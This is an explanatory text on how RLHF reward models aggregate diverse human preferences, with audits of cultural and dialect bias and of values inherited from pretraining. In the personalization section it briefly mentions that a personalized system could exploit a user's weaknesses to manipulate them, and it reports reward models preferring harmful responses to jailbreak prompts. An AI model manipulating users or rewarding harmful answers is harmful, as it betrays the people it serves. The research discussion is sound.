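Suppose 100 people compare the two pieces of advice about the manager's mistaken plan. Sixty prefer the plain-spoken response A, and 40 prefer B, the private question. If training uses all 100 votes, A's fitted lead is 0.41. With a penalty of strength β = 0.1, the ideal model then multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by about 58 for every user, rather than writing B for 40% of them.

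Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, which exaggerates the lead. If opinion splits 60 to 40 on many similar pairs and three random raters judge each one, A wins the majority vote on about 65% of pairs, and its fitted lead rises to 0.61. With five raters per pair, the lead rises to 0.77. Adding raters therefore makes the majority look larger, even though opinion is still split 60 to 40. Ali and colleagues got better results from keeping every rating than from majority votes, though this also gave the model more data.

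Counting preference strength can reverse the outcome if the 40 choose stronger grades than the 60. But we can't tell from the ratings alone whether the 40 care more or just habitually choose the ends of the scale.

### The Borda count

With more than two responses, the winner can also depend on which other responses the raters compared. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that fitting one Bradley-Terry reward to people with different preferences ranks the responses by Borda count, an established voting rule. A response's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers adopt this rule even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

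*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third. If each person votes once on every pair of colours, red gets 7 votes, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins, although three of the five people rank blue first.

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes gives red a reward of 1.55, blue 1.24 and green 0. It predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, but only 40% do. Without the comparisons involving green, blue's reward would be 0.41 higher than red's. Similarly, a developer can change which of two responses earns more reward by changing the other responses in the dataset, even if every rater's opinion of those two stays the same.

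Majority preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose one rater ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward model fitted to these rankings gives all three responses the same reward, so it predicts an even split on every pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that, under general assumptions about preferences, such a cycle becomes almost certain to appear somewhere in the data as the pool of raters grows.

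A Borda count also ignores how much people gain or lose. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Suppose 20% of customers have low incomes, and information about the grant is worth 10 points to them and 1 point to everyone else. The replacement content is worth 1 point to low-income customers and 2 to the rest. The grant information has the higher average value, 2.8 points against 1.8, but training favours the replacement because 80% of customers prefer it.

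*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures this kind of loss by dividing the best achievable average value by the average value the trained model delivers. Here that ratio is 2.8 / 1.8, or about 1.6.

The two methods sometimes give the same ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Borda count ranks responses by average value if individual departures from the average are independent and follow the same, reasonably ordinary distribution for every response. Careless errors may come close to meeting this condition, but cultural differences often won't, because a group may object strongly to a few responses and agree with everyone else about the others. A Borda count also gives less weight to extreme reactions, which can be an advantage because a small group with very strong opinions could otherwise decide the outcome.

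They also prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone. A developer who wants that average also needs some measure of how strong each preference is, and then has to ask whether different groups use that measure in the same way.

The Borda result is an idealization that assumes unlimited data, random pairing of all possible responses, and a reward that can take any value for each response. In practice, raters see a few responses to each prompt, and the reward model has to estimate rewards for the rest from similar cases.

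Borda voting can also reward dishonesty. If the three people who like blue best pretend to prefer green to red, blue wins with 6 points to green's 5 and red's 4. Paid raters seldom have a reason to do this, but an organized group could try it on a chatbot that learns from public votes.

### When several answers are acceptable

A forced choice produces a winner even when a rater would accept both responses. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, tested how often this might matter in Malaysia. In their example, a response could date the country's independence to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. Both answers make sense, but people in different parts of the country may think of different events.

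The researchers used recurring topics from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts to write prompts about work, religion, language and other sensitive subjects. Three language models answered each prompt. Twenty Malaysians from several ethnic groups then marked responses as acceptable or unacceptable. Three people judged the responses to each of 107 prompts, and each person could accept all, some or none of the three responses.

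For 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two responses were acceptable to a majority. One prompt was about using Malay in a private company. All three people accepted a response with practical workplace advice, and two also accepted one that discussed the tension between national language and business custom. Chua and colleagues argue that keeping only the most popular response discards others that most people would accept.

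The 79% shows that people often accept several answers, which matters when they are forced to pick one. But it isn't evidence that people who accepted different answers had different cultural backgrounds or viewpoints. Participants accepted 625 of 963 responses, or 65%. If each judgment were an independent random draw with that chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would have two or more responses with majority support. The researchers also didn't compare ethnic groups.

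They also report that one set of responses won on 57 prompts, another on 36 and the last on 14, although majorities accepted a similar number from each set. But 44 prompts had a tie for first place, so the tie-breaking rule could account for much of the gap. Ordinary reward models also give the runner-up a somewhat lower reward rather than discarding it entirely, and the training penalty then affects how often the language model still produces it.

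### Predicting a range of opinions

Some reward models predict how much opinions of a response vary as well as their average. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. Their simplest version gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, as if opinions followed a bell curve. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

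where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns 0 into one half and large positive numbers into nearly 1. A wide spread moves the probability towards one half, even when the means differ.

Comparisons alone can't determine the scale of this model. A 60–40 split fits a difference of 0.25 between the means with a combined spread of 1 just as well as a difference of 2.5 with a spread of 10. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) resolves the ambiguity with coarse quality labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used graded comparisons, with fixed thresholds for slight and significant differences. Coarse grades can therefore help a reward model represent disagreement even if they add little to its accuracy.

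When tested on identifying contested pairs, the bell-curve models scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. A model that predicted the share of raters at each level of the 5-point scale scored 0.65 on HelpSteer2. All three scores were higher than those of the single-reward models but far from perfect. On MultiPref, the bell-curve model predicted which response raters preferred as well as the ordinary Bradley-Terry models did, so tracking disagreement did not make it less accurate.

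A bell curve has only one peak, so if half the raters give a response a 1 and half give it a 5, a curve fitted to their ratings peaks at 3, which nobody chose. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, avoid this with diffusion, a method best known from image generators. Their model starts with random noise and turns it into a reward in several steps. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of rewards that can have several peaks.

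The peaks became more distinct for responses on which people disagreed more, and using the model in RLHF improved the resulting language model. When the training data contain only comparisons, though, the researchers have to invent target rewards, with a fixed gap between each winner and loser. A response that some raters chose and others rejected has two targets, but these don't measure how strongly anyone felt.

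*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead proposes training a small set of reward functions, each representing a consistent point of view. If 60% of raters prefer response A to response B, about 60% of the functions should score A higher. The method doesn't require knowing which group a rater belongs to. Each function can be used to train a separate language model, but someone still has to decide which users get which model.

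Ordinary RLHF needs a single number, so developers who predict a range of opinions still have to summarize it, and most take the mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried a more cautious rule on Anthropic's public dataset, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The reward models' input didn't include which of the two a rater had been told to judge. The researchers tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

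| Reward model and training data | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward, helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single reward, harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single reward, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, both, scored by the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, both, scored by the lowest 1% | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Range of levels, both, scored by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
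| Range of levels, both, scored by the lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Scoring each response by the bottom end of its predicted range more than halved the failures of the best version without reducing accuracy. This rule suits judgments about harmful content, where one serious objection may be reason enough to avoid a response, but it could do damage elsewhere. Suppose a grieving user would welcome a mention of faith, but some raters dislike any mention of religion. The rule would favour a bland reply that nobody minds over one that many would find comforting.

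### Rewards for a community

A developer can also train a separate reward model for each community. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) did this for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada, using ratings from PRISM. It left out the United States and the United Kingdom because it treated them as representing majority opinion.

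Their method, SCPO, starts from a general reward model. It first removes most of the pairs on which that model already agrees with the country's raters, since these teach the model little about the country. It then gives less weight to pairs on which the two disagree strongly. In the basic version, the weight is e^d, capped at 1, where d is the general model's reward for the rater's preferred response minus its reward for the other. For example, a South African rater preferred a cautious answer about whether rich people control the government, but the general model scored it 1.4 points below the alternative, so the pair got a weight of e^(−1.4), or 0.25.

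The table shows the average percentage of pairs on which each reward model agreed with the raters in the seven countries. OpenAssistant and Tülu 3 are the general models the researchers started from.

| Training | OpenAssistant, all pairs | OpenAssistant, pairs the general model gets wrong | Tülu 3, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 0 (by definition) | 62.6 |
| All of the country's pairs, equally weighted | 62.1 | 27.4 | 62.9 |
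| Filtering only | 46.9 | 63.0 | 39.1 |
| Weighting only | 61.1 | 18.2 | 63.0 |
| Filtering and weighting | 62.7 | 40.6 | 61.4 |
| Filtering and weighting, tuned settings | 63.4 | 28.7 | 61.8 |

Oh and colleagues report gains of up to 7 points. The largest was in Mexico with OpenAssistant, where accuracy rose from 60.9% to 67.7%, but the tuned version's average gain across the seven countries was 1.3 points over ordinary training on the same country's data. With Tülu 3, the best version gained less than 0.2 points.

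The middle column covers the choices on which a country's raters differed from the general model. After ordinary training, OpenAssistant predicted 27.4% of these choices. Filtering and weighting together raised this to 40.6% without lowering overall accuracy, while the version with the best overall accuracy predicted only 28.7%. Weighting alone lowered the share to 18.2%, because it gives the least weight to the sharpest disagreements.

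The researchers have reason to distrust sharp disagreements, since some involve defective text, such as a reply about slices of cheesecake that ended in computer code. But a community's most distinctive convictions may also conflict sharply with the general model, and the formula doesn't distinguish those convictions from mistakes.

Each group has little data. The researchers included any remaining country with more than 20 raters and reserved 15% of the people for testing, so a country with 30 raters would have four or five people in the test set. Oh and colleagues also caution that preferences vary within a country and that averaging them can hide minorities. Saakyan and colleagues' results suggest that this is a serious limitation, because most of the variation in raters' strictness was within cultural zones. The training data were also all in English.

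### Rewards for one person

If groups are too varied for a shared reward, a developer could fit the reward to each user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) compares a model trained on averaged preferences to a single shoe size for everyone. People can be in the minority on formality, detail and tone at once, and such a model then serves them poorly on all three.

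In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with real users. Two years after PRISM, they invited back 530 of its participants from 52 countries and had each talk to four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and the second was the same model trained with DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings. The third, a personalized model, also learned a short code for each participant and combined it with the participant's prompt. The fourth received a written description of the user instead of extra training.

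Participants preferred both models trained on PRISM ratings to the other two, but the personalized model did only marginally better than the one trained on pooled ratings. Some participants' tastes may have changed in two years, and PRISM has only about 18 comparisons per person from which to learn the personal codes. A pooled model can also adapt to users indirectly, because different people ask different questions. If mostly religious people ask about prayer, the model can learn how they like such questions answered without any information about who is asking.

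This makes it hard to argue that an averaged model suits nobody, at least when the average comes from a varied group. Personalization may still help when people disagree more sharply. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared eight personalization methods on three datasets and found that performance differed by up to 36% between methods when users strongly disagreed. Most public research tests such methods on language models that simulate users. In *PRISM-X*, these simulated users ranked the four models in roughly the same order as people did but predicted individual people's choices poorly.

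Personal reward models also need more data and computing time. The one in *P-GenRM* (2026) needs three of a user's past choices, and it is slower than a model that produces a number directly because it writes out an analysis before each score. A new user has no past choices, so the personalized model in *PRISM-X* uses a code that captures what its users have in common.

The more serious objection to personalization is that a model can learn harmful preferences as easily as harmless ones. Dong and colleagues found that personalization could make models up to 20% worse on safety. Gârbacea lists further risks, including that a system could use what it knows about a user's weaknesses to manipulate them, and that the user could gradually encounter a narrower range of views. A chatbot that always satisfies someone's current values may give them less reason to reconsider those values. Separate models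 for each person would also be hard to audit.

Gârbacea proposes personalizing style, tone and technical level, but keeping factual accuracy and protections against harm the same for all users. Sensitive topics would fall in between and need safeguards. The line isn't always clear, because advice can affect people other than the user. For example, a user who likes plain speaking might want a chatbot to recommend it, even if following that advice means correcting their manager in public.

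### When should disagreement count?

Whether a developer should preserve disagreement depends on why they asked for the judgments. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three models of what raters are for. In the extension model, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. In the evidence model, raters help the designers learn a fact or a community's standards. In the authority model, raters decide how the language model should behave because they represent the public.

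| Purpose | Whom to ask | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | As error, so a majority label is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | As error, so a majority label is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's standards | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | As part of the answer, so record the share on each side |
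| Authority | A random, representative sample | As legitimate, so choose a fair rule for settling it |

The safe dose of paracetamol is a matter of fact. If 40% of raters accept a dangerous dose, the developer should find out who is right, because preserving the split would make the reward model worse. Taking a majority vote would also fail if most raters made the same mistake. Whether a joke is offensive in Malaysia depends on a community's standards, so the developer wants to learn how raters are split, and throwing out those who disagree with the others would spoil the result.

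Coyne classes OpenAI's work on InstructGPT as extension, because the company wrote that it was aligning the model to its researchers' preferences, and it favoured contractors who agreed with them. Anthropic's work comes closer to evidence, because the company let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Problems arise when a project mixes incompatible purposes, for instance by recruiting raters to represent the public and then removing those who disagree with the designers. A company that does this may also appear to share responsibility for the model's behaviour with the public while still controlling that behaviour itself.

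These distinctions are harder to apply to manners. Coyne recommends extension for style, partly because a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks, but treats the cultural appropriateness of a tone as a question about community standards. Speaking plainly to a manager could be a question of either kind. If it is a question of style, the company may choose response A and ignore the 40 raters who objected, but if it depends on what people find courteous, the company needs to know who those raters are and whether they come from the places where it offers the chatbot.

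Coyne favours authority for politically controversial questions, with majority rule as a possible default. Majority rule is justified partly because people who lose one vote may win the next, but this justification is weaker for a cultural minority whose members share views on many related questions. A group that makes up 30% of raters could lose every vote on religion, family and politeness, and the trained model would then follow the majority on all of them. Coyne suggests separate procedures for separate qualities, so that a vote on courtesy doesn't decide a question of medicine. The developer would still have to combine the results into one reward, which again raises the question of who should decide how much each quality counts.

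## Do reward models favour some cultures and dialects?

However a developer merges raters' judgments, the reward model will mostly score responses that no rater has seen. Researchers audit these scores for bias by keeping a text's content the same while changing its dialect, its cultural setting or the group whose view it expresses, then comparing the rewards.

### How to audit a reward model

Suppose an auditor writes two versions of the question about the manager's mistaken plan, one from an office worker in Chicago and one from an office worker in Manila. A reward model might score the two pieces of advice like this:

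| User's location | A (plain-spoken) | B (private question) | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Manila | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Both responses score 1.1 points lower in the Manila version. This does not affect training, even though it looks like a bias against Filipino users, because training uses only A's lead over the other response, and that lead is the same in both cities. An audit should therefore compare responses to the same prompt. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) found that average rewards differed significantly between demographic groups in every model it tested. In Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, one of the fairer models, 24 of 28 pairs of groups differed. Such averages are informative only if the groups' prompts are comparable.

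An audit can't determine whether A's lead ought to be the same in both cities. If people in Manila find public correction ruder, a good reward model would rank B higher there. Equal rewards are a more natural standard for dialect, where the two texts mean the same thing. An audit of a finished model also doesn't identify the cause of a difference, which could be the ratings, the language model the developer built the reward model on, or the auditor's mistakes in rewriting the text.

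### African American Language

African American Language is a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) compared it with White Mainstream English, their term for what most people call standard American English. They used software to rewrite 1,843 RewardBench prompts and their pairs of responses in African American Language, applying ten grammar rules and ten pronunciation rules. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" They also used 2,365 human-written pairs of texts, mostly tweets and their mainstream equivalents.

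The table shows results for 17 reward models. Effect sizes are differences in reward measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Test | Texts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better response | Rewritten by software | Accuracy 1 to 7 points lower in African American Language, 4 on average |
| Same text in both dialects | Rewritten by software | All 17 models favour mainstream English (0.44 to 1.03) |
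| Same text in both dialects | Written by people | Six models favour mainstream English, nine favour African American Language, two neither |
| Replies to a prompt in African American Language | Rewritten by software | All 17 favour mainstream English (0.34 to 0.85) |
| Replies to a prompt in mainstream English | Rewritten by software | All 17 favour mainstream English (0.39 to 0.96) |

The fall in accuracy was statistically significant for 12 models. One of the models gave the higher score to a refusal when the question about the partner's PIN was in mainstream English, but gave the higher score to the answer "1234" when the question and responses were in African American Language.

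The evidence that reward models prefer mainstream English is weaker, because the only texts on which all 17 models showed this preference were rewritten by software. Speakers of African American Language rated social media posts rewritten with the software's pronunciation rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. One rewritten response contained "uploat" instead of "upload", which a reward model might penalize as a spelling mistake. The human-written texts avoid this problem, but Mire and colleagues had to score them without a prompt, whereas reward models normally score a response to a prompt.

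*The Dialect Tax* (2026) also found no uniform penalty for African American Language. Most of the reward models it tested scored the dialect differently from standard English, but each favoured the dialect on some tasks and standard English on others. Words and word fragments found only in the dialect versions scored higher than those found only in the standard ones, so a penalty on unfamiliar words can't explain the differences.

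In the tests with rewritten texts, the user's dialect made little difference to the preference for mainstream replies. The average effect was 0.57 when the prompt was in African American Language and 0.62 when it was in mainstream English. Training on such rewards would push a chatbot to answer nearly everyone in mainstream English, though some users may want that. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language found a chatbot that used their dialect less trustworthy than one that used standard English. People may want a chatbot to understand their dialect without wanting it to reply in it.

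### Agreement with different groups

Another kind of audit checks whose choices a reward model predicts best. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, ran nine reward models on PRISM and counted how often each preferred the response that the participant had scored higher. For each of nine characteristics, they measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement. The table shows six of these gaps.

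| Characteristic | Average gap (percentage points) | Range across models | Models with significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 11.6 | 7.8 to 16.1 | 8 of 9 |
| English proficiency | 7.7 | 4.2 to 11.1 | 4 of 9 |
| Location | 5.9 | 2.7 to 8.1 | 8 of 9 |
| Ethnicity | 5.8 | 3.5 to 8.4 | 9 of 9 |
| Age | 3.7 | 1.0 to 5.4 | 8 of 9 |
| Gender | 2.5 | 0.8 to 5.6 | 4 of 9 |

The gap for religion is partly a result of comparing more groups. The study distinguishes ten religious groups but only three genders, and the highest and lowest of ten small groups will differ a lot by chance alone. If a model agreed equally well with everyone and each group had 200 pairs of responses, the expected gap would be about 11 points for ten groups and 6 for three. The significance tests account for group size, so they are better evidence than the gaps, but they treat all pairs as independent even though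 each participant contributed many.

PRISM participants also wrote their own prompts, so the content differed between groups, and some groups may have answered less consistently. Suppose a reward model matches the real preferences of two groups 70% of the time. If one group makes mistakes in 10% of its choices and the other in 20%, the measured agreement will be 66% for the first and 62% for the second, although the model is equally good for both.

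In a second test, Li, Fang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer one set of controversial questions as a member of each group would, and scored the answers with a reward model. Non-religious answers averaged −6.33, Christian ones −6.94, Muslim ones −7.08 and Buddhist ones −7.23. Answers from the United States averaged −5.30 and those from Latin America and the Caribbean −6.10. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.75, the average gap between non-religious and Muslim answers, means that 68% of raters would prefer the higher-scoring answer. But GPT-4o may write a stilted or stereotyped answer when it imitates a Muslim, so the reward model may be penalizing the writing instead of the opinion.

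*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models' scores for the answer options in US opinion surveys with people's actual answers. It converted the scores into percentages, with each option's share proportional to e raised to its reward. These percentages were closest to the answers of people from the American South with less formal education. The ranking of groups by closeness was fairly similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67.

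The results of this method depend on the scale of the rewards. Rewards of 1, 0 and 0 for three options become shares of 58%, 21% and 21%, while rewards of 5, 0 and 0 become about 99%, 1% and 1%, even though the ranking is the same. A model whose rewards are close together will therefore resemble any group whose members are evenly divided, whatever those members think. This could explain some of the similarity between models.

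Li, Fang and colleagues also tried to reduce the gaps. They trained reward models to score different groups' answers to the same question more equally, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. In a Llama-based model, the average agreement gap fell from 5.5 points to 3.1, but accuracy on ordinary chat questions fell from 91.6% to 81.8%. A smaller gap can also mean a worse model, since one that chose at random would agree with every group half the time and have no gap. Here, agreement rose for some poorly served groups and fell slightly for some well-served ones. In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) instead build formal fairness constraints into the reward model's original training.

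### Does a reward model know what suits a culture?

A reward model can treat groups equally and still know little about their customs. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark that tests this knowledge with 8,576 questions in ten languages about everyday customs, values, safety and idioms. Each question has four responses, only one of them right, so guessing scores 25%. Leading language models wrote the right responses using a reference text about the culture, and a pool of 24 models wrote the wrong ones using references that didn't match the question.

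Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, a general language model acting as a judge, scored highest at 76.5%. The best conventional reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, scored 73.0%. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a conventional reward model based on Llama, scored higher than Qwen3 in English (77.5% to 71.5%) but lower in Vietnamese (64.3% to 78.4%). The questions differ between languages, so a model's English and Vietnamese scores can't be compared directly. But both models were tested on the same questions in each language, so the reversal suggests that the Llama-based model is relatively weaker in Vietnamese.

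The leading models did best on safety and worst on values. The questions about values come from the World Values Survey, and people in the same country answer them differently. These questions have no single right answer, unlike questions about the meaning of an idiom.

CARB predicts fairly well how a reward model will affect a language model's cultural knowledge. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter language model with 17 different reward models and tested the resulting models on three other sets of cultural questions. The reward models' CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the test scores. Scores on M-RewardBench, a translation of RewardBench into other languages, explained less than 10%, so CARB's predictions probably don't just reflect general ability in many languages. However, GPT-4o graded two of the three tests. The tests also mostly measure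 knowledge and helpfulness, so they can't show whether CARB predicts a trained model's values or manners.

The researchers also tested which changes to a response affect the reward models' scores. In a response that begins "In China, people give children money in red envelopes at New Year", changing "red" to "white" makes it wrong, because white envelopes are for funerals, while deleting "In China" or rephrasing the sentence leaves the custom the same. On 300 examples from Arabic, Chinese and Spanish, changes to the custom affected the strongest reward models' scores most, while the weaker models' scores were affected more by changes to the country label, the wording or the language. A language model trained with a weak reward model might therefore learn to mention a country often without learning its customs.

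*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that language affected the scores of every conventional reward model tested, even when the responses were translations of each other. Such effects can be hard to see on a coarse scale. The paper found that scores for good responses vary less because many are near the top of the scale, so differences between languages are clearer in the scores for worse responses.

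Zhang, Chen and colleagues tried to improve cultural judgment by training language models to write criteria for a culture before choosing a response. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose from 62.6% to 78.8% on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB. But an existing method reached 75.5% with the same starting model and a comparable training setup, so most of the gain probably came from the new data.

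### What a reward model inherits

Li, Fang and colleagues suggest that the gaps they found arise because rating work is concentrated in certain countries, but they didn't test this. A direct test would be to train reward models from different language models on identical ratings. Any difference between the reward models must then come from something other than the raters.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, did this after examining ten leading reward models, six built on Meta's Llama 3 models and four on Google's Gemma 2. They used exhaustive token search, which takes a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scores every token (a word or word fragment) in the model's vocabulary as the answer. The search is therefore certain to find the one-token answers with the highest and lowest rewards. In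 earlier work with this method, a Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

For a broader test, the researchers asked for the best or worst thing in 54 ways and had the reward models score words from a psychological dictionary as answers. The words fell into two categories: agency, which covers individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, which covers relationships ("friends", "love"). For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, so the models were not just favouring familiar words. The effect sizes were moderate (0.40 to 0.43). On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five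 communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models.

A second dictionary gave less certain results. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based models did as both the best and the worst thing, so the difference can't be read simply as greater respect for authority.

The preference for agency or communion was already present before any preference training. Llama 3.2 3B gave agency words relatively higher probabilities than Gemma 2 2B did, both in the base models and after instruction training. To compare all the words the two models might say, Christian and colleagues used the same relationship as DPO, in which the logarithm of the ratio of two models' probabilities acts as a reward. The plain ratio exaggerates the importance of words that neither model would say, so they weighted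 it by the average probability:

score = ½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

Here p is Gemma's probability for a word and q is Llama's. If Gemma gives a word a probability of 0.1 and Llama gives it 0.5, the score is 0.48. If the probabilities are one in a billion and one in a million, the plain ratio is much larger, but the score is only 0.000003. Among more than 85,000 tokens, "Freedom" scored highest, and only a formatting mark scored lower than "Love". "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 comparisons of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, and the gap generally grew with model size.

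For the controlled runs, the researchers trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap between them narrowed during the first third of training, then stayed roughly constant. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for words like "choice" and the Llama-based one raised its scores for words like "families", which brought the two closer, but they still differed.

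They then used between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset. More data reduced the gap between the Llama- and Gemma-based reward models, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to offset it. A reward model built on Qwen favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one did, and it still differed from the other two after the largest run. Other researchers' Llama- and Gemma-based models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training method was designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities, and it may have preserved the model's values too.

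The runs don't establish a general threshold of 100,000. Each model went through its data twice, so the largest run also made about eight times as many updates as the smallest. The researchers trained only a small set of added parameters, which may change the original model less than full training would. The one-word answers are also much shorter than the responses raters usually judge, though earlier work found similar patterns in answers of several tokens.

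Raters can't be responsible for a difference between two models trained on identical ratings, but they may be responsible for preferences the models share, which this comparison can't detect. The choice of ratings probably matters too. Li, Fang and colleagues found markedly different agreement gaps in two reward models built on Mistral 7B and trained on different preference data. A likely explanation for both results is that ratings change a reward model most on the kinds of question they cover, while the original language model has more influence elsewhere. If few comparisons involve manners at work, a developer could hire raters in Manila and still get a reward model that scores courtesy mainly according to patterns learned in pretraining.

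### Training on native speakers' judgments

One remedy is to collect judgments about the culture itself from people who know it. Oh and colleagues trained their country-specific reward models in English, so the models may not reflect preferences in Spanish or Hebrew. *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) used native languages instead. Its 3,490 questions are mostly about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, including customs, proverbs and social norms. Native speakers ranked the responses by cultural appropriateness and rated them from 1 to 10.

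The researchers used the highest- and lowest-rated response to each question to train four language models directly with DPO, so the study doesn't test reward models. They compared the results with those of training on general preference datasets, which they describe as 3 to 17 times larger. That is true of the main Arabic and Japanese sets, but the Chinese sets had 1,100 to 2,000 pairs, similar to CARE's 1,500. GPT-4o rated the models' answers to 150 test questions per culture on a scale of 1 to 10. The table shows three of the models.

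| Model and culture | Before training | Best general dataset | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, Chinese | 6.49 | 6.38 | 6.90 |
| Gemma2-9B, Arab | 5.33 | 5.77 | 5.85 |
| Gemma2-9B, Japanese | 5.09 | 5.06 | 5.28 |
| Llama3.1-8B, Chinese | 3.78 | 4.16 | 4.89 |
| Llama3.1-8B, Arab | 3.30 | 3.88 | 3.87 |
| Llama3.1-8B, Japanese | 2.63 | 2.67 | 3.11 |
| Mistral-7B, Chinese | 3.53 | 3.69 | 3.61 |
| Mistral-7B, Arab | 2.11 | 2.22 | 2.39 |
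| Mistral-7B, Japanese | 2.34 | 2.22 | 2.35 |

Including the fourth model, Qwen2.5-7B, CARE beat the best general dataset in 10 of 12 cases, though many of the leads were small. Guo and colleagues conclude that preference training helps little when a model starts out knowing too little about a culture. Mistral fits this description, but Llama also started with a low score on Chinese culture and gained more than any other model.

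More pretraining text had a much larger effect. The original Llama3.1-8B scored 2.63 on Japanese culture, while a version with additional training on Japanese text, including example answers, scored 5.69. CARE then raised that score to 6.01.

Only two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese speakers did the main rating. Two people can't represent the differences between Morocco and Iraq, or between generations in either country. Additional raters mostly agreed with them, but many of the questions concern facts, on which native speakers should agree. Native speakers also had to look up many answers. They immediately knew the answer to only 17% of the questions about Japanese cultural entities, such as particular people, places or foods, and 20% of those about Arabic language and proverbs. For social norms, they immediately knew at least 87% of the answers in all three cultures.

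## What habits do trained models pick up from raters?

A reward model's leanings reach users through the language model trained on its scores. This training can turn a preference too slight to notice in any one rater's choices into a habit that appears in most responses.

### How a slight lean becomes a habit

If two responses are equally good but raters choose the one with a bulleted list 52% of the time, the fitted reward difference is ln(52/48), or about 0.08. This split can't be distinguished from chance in 100 comparisons. But the preference consistently favors lists, so it doesn't average out as random mistakes do. With 10,000 comparisons, the margin of error is about one percentage point, and a reward model can learn the preference.

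Training can make a language model use lists more often than raters chose them. If lists score higher, each update makes them a little more likely, until the penalty for moving away from the starting model outweighs the gain. In the ideal solution, a score advantage of 0.08 multiplies the starting model's odds of writing a list by e^(0.08/β), where β is the strength of the penalty.

| Penalty strength β | Odds of a list multiplied by | If the starting model used lists 10% of the time | If it used them 50% of the time |
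|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 11% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 20% | 69% |
| 0.05 | 5.0 | 36% | 83% |
| 0.01 | about 3,000 | 99.7% | nearly 100% |

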